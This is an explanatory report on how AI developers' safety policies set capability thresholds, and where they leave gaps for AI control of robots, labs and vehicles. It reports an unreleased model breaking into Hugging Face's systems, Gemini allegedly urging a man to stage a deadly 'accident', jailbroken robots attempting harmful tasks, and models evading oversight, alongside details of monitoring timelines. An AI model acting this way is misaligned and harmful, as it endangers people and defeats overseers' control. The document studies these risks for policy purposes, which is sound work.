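# Setting capability thresholds for AI control of physical systems in lab safety policies

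## What are capability thresholds, and what does it mean for AI to control a physical system?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a decision not to proceed. Companies that build advanced models set these thresholds in published policies on severe risks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluation group METR examined twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in most of them. The familiar thresholds concern weapons, hacking and AI research. A physical-control threshold would cover the ability to operate machines that act on the physical world, such as robots, vehicles, laboratory instruments and industrial equipment.

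### From a threat to a decision

Safety policies are built on conditional rules. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. One advantage is that people who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little beyond testing until the ability appears. The approach also has a precedent in biology, since Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

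Setting a threshold starts with a threat scenario, a concrete account of how harm could happen. In the primer's example, a person with no special training produces a chemical or biological weapon by using a model in place of an expert adviser. The developer then works out what ability the model would need for the scenario to happen, and that ability becomes the threshold. In this example, the primer sets the threshold at advice good enough to give a malicious actor a substantial chance of success. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm in foreseeable ways.

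Next, evaluators have to test whether a model has the ability. The ideal experiment would give novices some money, time and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Evaluators can instead set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or have a human expert take the model's place over chat to learn which steps are hardest. More often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show that a model is near it.

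Tests are imprecise and models improve between them, so developers also set an early-warning level below the threshold. Google DeepMind calls these levels alert thresholds, and a model that reaches one may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. The company then assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan, rather than applying safeguards automatically. If the model is still far from the real threshold, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

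If the model is close to the threshold, the lab applies safeguards. Some, such as refusal training and monitoring, stop users from drawing out the dangerous behaviour. Others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

People make the final decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the more serious thresholds, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It may also consider whether rival models with the same ability are already public with weaker protections. The commitments are less binding than their if-then wording suggests. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the current version of Anthropic's policy, argues that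 commitments need not be ironclad to be useful, because a company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has itself tied to safety.

Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for release. The list covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. This matters for AI control of machines because a danger without a threshold triggers no response under the framework, although the company leaves such risks to its other responsibility practices and keeps looking for new domains to add.

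### Capability, propensity and affordance

A threshold has to distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what it is connected to and permitted to do). People often conflate the three when they talk about a "dangerous AI".

Propensity is probably the least intuitive of these, because it has no right answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour and gives a way to measure them. One test item offers a model $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a model that takes the certain $10 gives up some expected money for safety, and one that tries for the $500 gives up more for a small chance of a large prize. Neither choice shows a lack of skill. The researchers built tests for risk aversion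 and three other tendencies, and found that models with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance because their propensities differed.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems as examples of affordances. It adds that how close a model gets to the upper limit of its capabilities in a given setting depends partly on its affordances. A capable model may therefore look weak without tools.

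The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists "capabilities to control physical systems" among the capabilities that can create large-scale risk. It lists access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, separately under affordances. Its glossary defines neither "control" nor "physical system".

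### Three ways to control a machine

A physical system can be defined as equipment that changes something outside the computer when it receives a signal, such as by lifting an arm, opening a valve, braking a car, or pumping liquid into a tube. A model controls such a system when its output determines what the equipment does and no person carries out each step. If a technician reads a model's advice and then turns the valve by hand, the model is providing uplift, which is help with a task the person still performs, and does not control the system.

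An AI controls a physical system most directly when it outputs the movements themselves, such as turning a joint by a set number of degrees or closing a gripper. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model of this type in November. The previous model, which *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced in July, was meant to control a robot's whole body, from the feet to the fingertips.

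A model can also plan while other software moves the machine. It watches a scene, breaks a job into steps and passes each step to a controller, which may itself be a motor-command model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model for this kind of work that can understand video, coordinate tools and get several robots to work together. A planning mistake can cause harm even when the controller works perfectly. For example, if the plan puts two chemicals that react violently into the same bin, the controller will carry it out, and collision avoidance will not help.

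Finally, a model can write code or call tools that run equipment. A pipetting robot or a building's ventilation usually has a software interface, and a model that can write a script for a website can write one for that interface too. The model needs no robot training, and it may finish its work before the machine starts moving. The EU Code counts interaction with hardware as a form of tool use and lists physical control separately. In practice the modes overlap, since a planner often calls tools. A threshold that applied only to robot models would miss an ordinary coding model that runs the pumps in a chemical plant.

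### How a robot foundation model works

A conventional industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed. A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that turns instructions and sensor input into robot actions across many tasks. Most current ones are vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and output actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google built RT-2 by taking a language model that could also handle images and training it to generate robot actions directly.

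A language model works on tokens, small units of text, and repeatedly predicts which token comes next. Software can turn a camera image into units of the same kind, so the picture and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" enter the model as one long sequence. Designers can represent movement as tokens too. If a robot's gripper can travel up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, they can divide that 10-centimetre range into 256 slots, each about 0.4 millimetres wide, and give each slot its own token. They can do the same for the other directions, for rotation and for the opening of the gripper. The model then specifies one small movement by predicting a handful of tokens. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second, until the cup is on the shelf. Some newer designs output short stretches of continuous motion instead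 of using slots, but they follow the same cycle.

The model is trained on recordings of robots doing tasks, many of them steered by a person, and learns which movement should follow which picture. Its earlier training on text and images from the web helps it handle objects that don't appear in the recordings.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the policy problems that AI systems with bodies raise, points out that such robots inherit weaknesses from the language models inside them. Researchers have already used jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, to make commercially available robots attempt harmful physical tasks. The paper also describes failures of basic understanding, such as a humanoid robot that does not work out why a full glass of milk should not go on a tilted table. Behaviour learned in simulation also often fails to carry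 over to real rooms, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a general-purpose model can read images, plan and write code. A warehouse manager asks it in a chat window how to clear a blocked aisle, and it writes out a sensible order of moves. Nothing in the warehouse changes unless someone carries them out.

Now the manager's firm connects the same model to a robotic arm. Software gives the model camera images and a list of bins, and accepts its commands to pick and place. The model plans the same sensible order of moves, but the arm now carries them out with 20-kilogram crates, and a wrong guess about whether a worker has stepped clear can break bones. Propensity matters in a new way, because a tendency to guess when unsure, which led to a poor answer in the chat window, can now make the arm swing a crate while someone is in the way.

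A third customer uses the model to schedule experiments in an automated laboratory. The model chooses which samples go to the pipetting robot, how long the incubator runs, and what to try next based on the results. The danger is in what the laboratory makes and how many experiments it can run overnight with no one watching. The equipment itself probably won't hit anyone.

The model is the same in all these settings, with identical weights and the same score on any fixed test, so a threshold on capability alone applies equally to all of them. A threshold low enough to trigger safeguards in the laboratory also triggers them for the chat window, and raising it to exempt the chat window may leave the laboratory unexamined. The developer could attach conditions to the connections instead, but customers often make those connections themselves, months after release.

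*The Loss of Control Playbook* says that affordances partly determine how much of a capability shows, so a developer that tests a model without a robotic arm attached may underestimate it. Signatories of the EU Code must test under conditions that match expected use, including equivalent access to tools. They base those conditions on integrations planned for the model and on those already in use for similar models, if they know of them, so integrations unknown to the developer go untested.

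### Thresholds on compute, capability, use and outcomes

Besides capability, a rule can measure training compute, the total number of calculations used to make a model, which is the easiest thing to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer knows this number before running any tests, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and better model designs raise capability with no extra compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Even that use looks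 doubtful for models that control machines, because a small model trained on good robot data may handle an arm better than a far larger chatbot, and the model in the warehouse example used the same compute in every setting.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability thresholds the most common type. It defends them as a compromise because capabilities track danger more closely than compute does and are easier for developers to measure than risk is to estimate. The brief concedes that a capability threshold used alone may miss how people will use a system after release, which is the difficulty with the warehouse and the laboratory.

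A use threshold applies to how a model is deployed. A hypothetical example is a rule that applies whenever a model directs heavy equipment in a space shared with people. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, since some of its obligations depend on what an AI system is for. A use threshold easily distinguishes a model directing warehouse equipment from one answering questions in a chat window. But the developer may never see how a model is used, so much of the duty has to fall on the customer, whereas the companies' safety policies are about developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* finds little in those policies about who downstream may obtain a capability.

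Under an outcome threshold, a developer names results it considers intolerable, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. The Frontier Model Forum treats risk thresholds as a separate and more demanding type because they quantify both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Aviation regulators set this kind of threshold when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records and well-understood failures, which AI developers mostly lack. AI control of machines may be a partial exception because factories and roads have produced decades of accident statistics, but those statistics cover equipment that no general-purpose model controlled.

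Real policies mix types of threshold. One of Google DeepMind's AI-research thresholds is met when the model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, which a developer can confirm only after the fact. With a similarly worded threshold for robots, a developer would have to wait for an accident to confirm that a model had reached it.

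## What do AI labs' safety policies say about robots and other machines?

The published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain no threshold for AI control of physical systems. They mention robots, laboratory equipment and industrial systems, but only as part of another danger, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some of that wording covers more of the physical world than one might expect.

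### Inventing robots and operating them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the policy that mentions robotics by name. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, centers on a table of four thresholds and the safeguards Anthropic thinks they call for. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

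The automated-research threshold covers AI that can replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself".

This is an ability to invent robots, which has little to do with operating them. A model could design a better motor and a better way to train robot hands without ever moving a robot, while another model could drive a thousand forklifts without contributing to the science. Some laboratory research requires both abilities because testing an idea means running equipment. Even there, the threshold concerns how fast the research goes, not whether the equipment could harm people nearby.

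For now, Anthropic does not test for automated robotics research either. It says its evaluations will cover AI research only, because that work suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. It also argues that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The company counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
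- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A year at double speed would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Advances in robotics, however large, are not part of this calculation.

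### Sabotage and loss of control

Anthropic's threshold on misaligned systems is more likely to cover machines. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Because the threshold considers access, it can apply to a model that runs a laboratory without applying to the same model in a chat window, which a threshold based on capability alone cannot do.

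Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. Later, it may apply to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings". A model that balances supply and demand on a national power grid would normally fall outside the threshold, because a blackout, even a deadly one, would not usually make a later global catastrophe more likely. That holds even though the grid seems to be a high-stakes setting and the model has operators who rely on it, access to sensitive assets and a good deal of autonomy. A model that runs a laboratory full of dangerous pathogens is closer to the threshold, since it could quietly mislabel a sample that someone then takes out of containment. A model that moves crates in a warehouse is far from the threshold.

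Anthropic also notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. This fits a hidden flaw in safety-research code much better than a machine accident, which people tend to notice at once. The threshold also excludes mistakes, because a model that misjudges where a worker is standing has not sabotaged anything. It could therefore cover a few physical deployments with extraordinary stakes, but would miss nearly all others.

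Google DeepMind has a related level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The definition does not depend on where the model runs, so a model that plans a robot's work could reach it, but only if it were stealthy. A model that controlled a crane and judged distances badly would stay below the level if it made every decision in plain view.

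OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) treats a similar ability, "Long-range Autonomy", as a subject for research. It describes this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for one of the framework's existing threats, such as a cyberattack. The category therefore covers machines only if one of those threats involves them.

### Where the weapons and hacking thresholds reach machinery

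Two of the threats already covered by OpenAI's policy involve machines, and one comes closer to a physical-control threshold than anything else in the three companies' policies. OpenAI sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with that capability. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development.

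Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model also reaches that level if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says it will halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

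The equipment clause in OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model could do if somebody connected it to equipment, so it applies even if the developer sells no laboratory robots. It also covers control, not just uplift, because no person carries out the steps. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons instead describes a well-resourced team using the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, with the team still doing the work. A model with a technician's ordinary skills that could run a laboratory overnight might reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold, on helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, would probably cover it.

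Whether a model reaches the Critical level under OpenAI's clause depends on what it produces. A model that can grow a regulated pathogen unaided reaches that level, but one that can run a chemical reactor until it bursts does not, even if it uses the same kind of pumps and sensors.

OpenAI's other threat that involves machines is hacking. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The catastrophes OpenAI has in mind include the hacking of "military or industrial systems". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to reach this level. Stronger safeguards therefore already apply to a model whose hacking skills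 could extend to industrial equipment.

Google DeepMind also has a cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold.

Hacking is the wrong test for most AI-controlled machines, however, because their owners will have connected the AI on purpose. A power company that wants a model to run a turbine gives the model the password. The model needs no hacking skill, so a cyber threshold would not cover this case, even though the turbine can do as much damage as it could under an intruder's control.

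### How a new danger gets onto the list

Google DeepMind sets each critical level at the minimal capabilities needed for severe harm, so a new level has to start from a path to that harm. Take a hypothetical path that ends with a chemical plant releasing toxic gas. The model would have to understand the process, send commands to the valves, and get past the automatic shutdown. It would not have to walk, grip or recognise objects, so the minimal set would leave those skills out. The resulting level would describe skill with industrial control software, which a coding model might reach long before a robot model did. If the model could reach the valves only by hacking in, the cyber level might already be enough. Under this rule, better robots justify a new level only if someone shows how they would lead to severe harm.

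Google develops robot models, but the framework has no capability level for robotics and doesn't explain why. Google DeepMind says its early research identified the listed domains as the most likely sources of serious risk. It may have studied physical control and found no path to severe harm, or it may not have studied it yet.

The framework applies to frontier models, which Google DeepMind defines as highly general models whose agentic and reasoning abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A model that turns camera images into joint movements may not qualify. The company may run lighter checks on models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not promise to. A new capability level for controlling machines might therefore not cover some of the models that control them, unless Google DeepMind also widened its definition of a frontier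 model.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its critical levels. They mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company must still judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not need a safety case. The tracked levels so far cover weapons and misalignment, and the company says it may add more. The framework doesn't define "significant" or "severe" numerically, but a faulty fleet of robots seems more likely to injure dozens of people than to kill thousands, so a tracked level seems the natural place for that kind of risk.

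Google DeepMind sometimes sets a capability level before the research behind it is mature. It labels its level for harmful manipulation "exploratory", calls the underlying research nascent, and warns that the level may change substantially. It could also set an exploratory level for AI control of physical systems.

OpenAI has a more explicit test. It tracks a capability, which means that it sets thresholds and measures models against them, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

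- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
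- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Physical control easily meets the last criterion, because nobody can undo a release of toxic gas. The severity criterion is much harder to meet. It excludes ordinary robot accidents, even fatal ones, and leaves cases such as control of chemical plants, dams and very large fleets of vehicles. The "net new" criterion may be harder still, since industrial disasters happened long before AI. An engineer who sabotages his own plant with a model's help could have done the same in 2021. One person taking control of ten thousand delivery robots might count as new, because the criterion depends on scale and on who the attacker is. Whether anyone could measure such an ability is a separate problem.

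In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit these criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second list, Research Categories, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. This list covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat scenarios and tests for these capabilities, and to publish summaries where feasible.

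OpenAI's framework doesn't list physical control among its Research Categories, though the topic would be an obvious candidate. The framework therefore doesn't commit OpenAI even to studying physical control as a separate subject.

The framework does account for new connections changing the danger. OpenAI may have to reassess an existing model after a significant change in how it is made available, such as a major new feature. The company also accepts the lack of access to necessary output channels as one argument that a model cannot do harm, and connecting the model to a machine could invalidate that argument. But OpenAI has to reassess a model only if it has a plausible chance of reaching one of the listed thresholds, and connecting it to a forklift does not create such a chance.

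Anthropic could perhaps add AI control of physical systems more easily than other labs. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain in it how it chose which threats to assess. Its policy lists only the minimum set of threats to assess, so it could include physical control in its next report without amending the policy.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's list may soon change. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it would revise the framework. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence had suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules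 after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations would take part.

In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it wants the framework to fit future models more closely and to take account of "the environments in which they operate". That could cover factories, but the measures OpenAI described are for its own research computers. They include stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter limits on internet access, and detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token.

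These measures would not transfer easily to a robot. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. That is reasonably fast for a training run, but a robotic arm can break someone's ribs in under a second. A framework that covered machines would therefore also need safeguards that act before the arm moves.

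OpenAI still seems to be rewriting its Preparedness Framework. No new version appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the April 2025 criteria in place. OpenAI judged Astra by the existing thresholds in September. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases during training and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) described its safeguards from research to public release, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

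### Other developers and robot makers

The lack of a physical-control threshold at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI is weak evidence about the policies of Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies, including these five, and cautions that each policy is unique. The elements it finds in common are largely procedural, such as conditions for halting development and schedules for evaluation. Companies do borrow from one another, as when OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source of its five criteria, so a well-worded threshold at one company could spread to others.

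The policies discussed here, and the laws that accompany them, were developed around large general-purpose models, so they may not suit robotics companies. These include Figure, which builds humanoid robots, and Physical Intelligence, which develops models that can run many kinds of robot. A specialised robot model may, for instance, use too little training compute to fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If only chatbot makers adopted a physical-control threshold, it could miss the companies whose models control the most machines.

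### What California and the EU require

Some developers also have legal duties, which they may describe in separate documents. Anthropic, for example, addresses California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It lists four categories of risk, which do not include physical control: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

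The bar for harm is far lower here than in the Preparedness Framework. The risks covered include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A train derailment could meet that threshold, but a delivery fleet that killed one person in each of 60 cities over a year probably would not, unless regulators treated the deaths as one incident.

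However, a derailment's size alone does not bring it under one of the four categories. The most likely fit is loss of control, which includes "autonomous conduct" that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A robot that attacked people of its own accord would seem to qualify, but a model that derailed a train by mistakenly taking a bend too fast probably would not, because murder and assault generally require some form of intent. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe autonomy, deception and evasion of monitoring, and their more concrete examples are about software. The company calls most of these tiers exploratory.

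OpenAI reads SB 53 as requiring a developer to assess certain catastrophes that a machine might cause, but not to assess physical control as a separate capability.

The EU Code names both physical control and access to physical systems, so signatories have reason to consider both when they analyse a model. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to satisfy the Code and still gave physical control no category or tier, which suggests that OpenAI treats it as a contributor to other risks. This is a defensible reading of the Code, which seems to call for attention to physical control without requiring a threshold for it.

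The table gives the wording in each document that comes nearest to physical control, and the main gap it leaves.

| Policy | Date | Nearest wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research in fields including "robotics"; misaligned systems in "high-stakes settings" | Evaluations cover AI research only; sabotage must raise the odds of a global catastrophe |
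| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Stealthy models that could undermine "human control" | No level for operating machines; some robot models may not count as frontier models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025; rewrite under way | A model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat; hacking of industrial systems | Misses other physical harms by machines whose owners connect the model willingly |
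| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | "Autonomous conduct" equivalent to murder or assault | Accidents probably fall outside; no tier for physical control |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | "Capabilities to control physical systems" | No definition and, it seems, no required threshold |

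## Which dangers from AI-controlled machines do existing rules leave open?

Existing rules deal fairly well with machines that hit people, but less well with machines that cause harm in other ways, such as by mixing the wrong chemicals. Almost none of the rules apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that a customer connects to equipment.

The case for closing that gap with a physical-control threshold depends on four claims. First, an AI system that pursues physical harm, whether on its own initiative or on someone's orders, today usually needs people to carry it out. Second, capable robots would remove that need. Third, one faulty or compromised model can act through many machines. Fourth, a model that runs on the robot itself is hard to monitor or withdraw. Two new organisations that exist to work on the problem present these claims most fully, so their concessions are stronger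 evidence than their warnings.

### The need for human hands

*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the US nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini allegedly gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would eliminate a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute argues that a model with a robot body would not have needed him to carry out the plan.

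The case is weaker evidence than it looks. On this account, the man was willing to wait for the truck, and the plan failed because the truck didn't arrive, so a robot in his place wouldn't have found it either. The institute also notes that the behaviour came out of a long conversation, and says it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted.

A robot adds little to most crimes, because people can already commit them by hand. It adds more when a crime would endanger the attacker, has to happen in many places at once, or needs accomplices. Needing accomplices is a safeguard of sorts, because they can get suspicious, refuse or call the police. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of the research lab Convergent Robotics, give the extreme example of a coup, which normally needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it. They argue that a few people at the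 top might be enough in a sufficiently automated army.

### What robots still can't do

The institute largely accepts the obvious objection that robots are clumsy. It says that getting people to do physical tasks would "certainly" be easier for today's frontier systems than doing them with a robot. Robot foundation models typically succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time in controlled tests, and errors add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step of a ten-step task 90 per cent of the time, it gets through all ten without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). A robot can often retry a failed step, but some mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a flask, can't be undone.

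Models trained on large and varied robot datasets have also failed at unfamiliar manipulation tasks in tests cited by Alt and colleagues. But they also report that π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, worked impressively in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build such models, by the Physical AI Safety Institute's count. They are betting that data from deployed robots will improve how models control movement as much as internet text improved how they handle language. The institute thinks they may be right.

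Robot models are still clumsy, so probably none would reach a well-drawn threshold today. This is a weak objection to setting one, since developers write thresholds for abilities that models don't yet have. It also doesn't apply to equipment that engineers built for software to run.

### Equipment that needs no dexterity

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotech company, connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. They had GPT-5 look for cheaper ways to make a protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive.

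GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments and sent the designs to the laboratory. Robotic carts handled the liquids, incubated the mixtures and measured their fluorescence, according to R&D World. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, formed new hypotheses and designed the next batch. OpenAI says the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's paper, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40 per cent relative to the best earlier result, while the amount of protein per litre rose by 27 per cent.

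GPT-5 controlled this equipment rather than just giving advice, but it needed no skill at moving a gripper. Much of its ability came from the systems it was connected to. Besides the laboratory itself, Ginkgo Bioworks lists internet access and a computer with data-analysis packages. The setting was also favourable because the process was widely used, the facility was designed for automation and people had chosen the goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* described the results as measurable and the limitations as significant.

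Other laboratories have since gone further in some respects. AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 experimental steps, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google has tested agents that design molecules, run the experiments on a liquid-handling robot and revise their designs. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) says Google's software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the arm's position and the volume of liquid in each well. The software checks for problems such as a collision or the wrong container before it sends a command.

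Those checks protect the equipment and the experiment. In Google's prototype, scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. The sequence review is the step most likely to catch a dangerous product, but a laboratory running thousands of experiments a week would be tempted to automate it.

Connecting a model to equipment is getting easier too. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel. Setting up such equipment typically takes weeks or months, partly because most devices don't communicate with one another. Forlini (2026) calls the standard Anthropic's first move into physical AI. Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for operating machines, so the company is helping to make these connections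 common before saying what level of ability would make them dangerous.

These laboratories still involve people, as the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, indicates. But a student who frees a jammed arm or a technician who refills a reagent can do so without knowing what the experiment is for. They are therefore a weaker safeguard than an accomplice who has to understand the plan to carry it out.

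Alt and colleagues warn that an automated laboratory could synthesise and release hazardous compounds by accident, by intention or on command. GPT-5's work on protein costs was far less dangerous, but it shows that a model can direct thousands of physical experiments long before robots can reliably tidy a kitchen.

### One model, many machines

A road sign that misleads one driverless car can mislead thousands of others running the same software, whereas a human driver's misreading is usually an isolated mistake. In 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled about 4,000 of them after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles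 from state freeways* (2026). An attacker could also exploit shared software, and the Physical AI Safety Institute warns that one compromised model or update channel would affect many machines at once.

Shared software also makes repair easier. A company can correct thousands of cars with one update, which is impossible with human drivers, so a large fleet may become safer with every fault that engineers find. But at least one round of repairs was not enough to prevent further incidents in the construction zones. California's regulator said the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents in May.

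The size of the fleet also limits the harm. Suppose an attacker took over 4,000 cars, about as many as Waymo recalled, and each car that hit someone caused one death. Half the fleet would have to hit someone to reach the thousands of victims, say 2,000, in the severity criterion of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Slightly more than one car in 80 would be enough to pass SB 53's bar of 50 deaths. An attack on a crowd could kill several people per car, and fleets will grow, but the danger from today's fleets seems closer to SB 53's scale than to OpenAI's.

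### Models that run on the robot

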